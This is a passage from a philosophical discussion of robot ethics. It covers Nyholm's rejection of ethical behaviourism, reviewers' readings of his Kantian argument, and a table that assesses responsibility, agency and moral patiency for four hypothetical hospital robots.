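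Nyholm rejects ethical behaviourism. He thinks the mind behind the behaviour is what matters morally, and that behaviour is only evidence of it. In *Sven Nyholm*, a review of Nyholm's book on humans and robots, Sand (2020) reports that Nyholm denies that robots have humanlike minds.

The operated robot seems to support Nyholm, since it talks like a person but has no mind of its own. A behaviourist can reply that we should also consider how the robot behaves when someone disconnects it from its operator, because it then behaves nothing like a person.

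The language-model robot is a harder case for the behaviourist. If it says "That hurts!" when someone kicks it, we can explain this by its training on human writing, without supposing that it feels pain. We can't explain a dog's yelp that way. But a behaviourist who accepts this difference is no longer judging by behaviour alone. Nyholm's approach also carries a risk: if we are wrong about what lies behind the behaviour, we might ignore real suffering.

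Even if robots have no minds, there may be reasons to treat them well. Nyholm suggests that Immanuel Kant's principle of respect for humanity could require us to treat some robots with respect, for humanity's sake rather than the robots'. Sand objects that Nyholm doesn't say whether the principle does require this, and that he gives people who aren't Kantians little reason to accept it.

Morales (2023), in *A Review of - Humans and Robots*, instead takes the same part of the book to mean that we should be considerate to humanoid robots because of the agency they exhibit. If that is right, the errand robot might deserve consideration that a lifelike doll doesn't. On Sand's reading, the doll and the robot could deserve the same respect, because their resemblance to people is what counts.

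There are also simpler reasons not to kick the robot. It belongs to the hospital, and the noise could frighten other visitors.

The table lists a verdict on each robot in the wrong-floor case. Much of what matters, such as the hospital's care and the accuracy of the directions, isn't part of any robot's agency profile. The proposal to consult particular dimensions therefore works only if we also consider these facts.

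| Practical question | Dimension or fact that matters | Recorded robot | Operated robot | Language-model robot | Errand robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is morally responsible for the delay? | People's control, care and knowledge of the risk | Whoever should have replaced the recording | The employee, or the hospital if it didn't tell her about the move | The hospital and the maker, unless they took reasonable care | The hospital and the maker, especially if nobody checked saved routes |
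| Is the machine itself to blame? | Moral agency | No | No | No, on the usual view of current AI | No, on the usual view of current AI |
| Could the machine be a legal agent? | What legislators stipulate, and for what purpose | Possible, but pointless | Possible, but pointless | Possible, but controversial | Possible, but controversial |
| Should a visitor rely on its directions? | Accuracy and accountability | Yes, if someone keeps the recording up to date | Yes, if the employee knows the building | Yes, if tests show that it follows the current floor plan | Yes, if it also replaces old routes |
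| Could it harm norms or relationships? | What it replaces, and whether it can hold a conversation | Yes, if staff stop helping visitors | Yes, if visitors treat the hidden employee as a machine | Yes, and more easily because it can converse | Yes, and more easily because it can converse and guide people |
| Is the machine a moral patient? | Sentience, or perhaps reflective endorsement of its interests | No | No, but the employee is | Doubtful | Doubtful, and its wheels make no difference |
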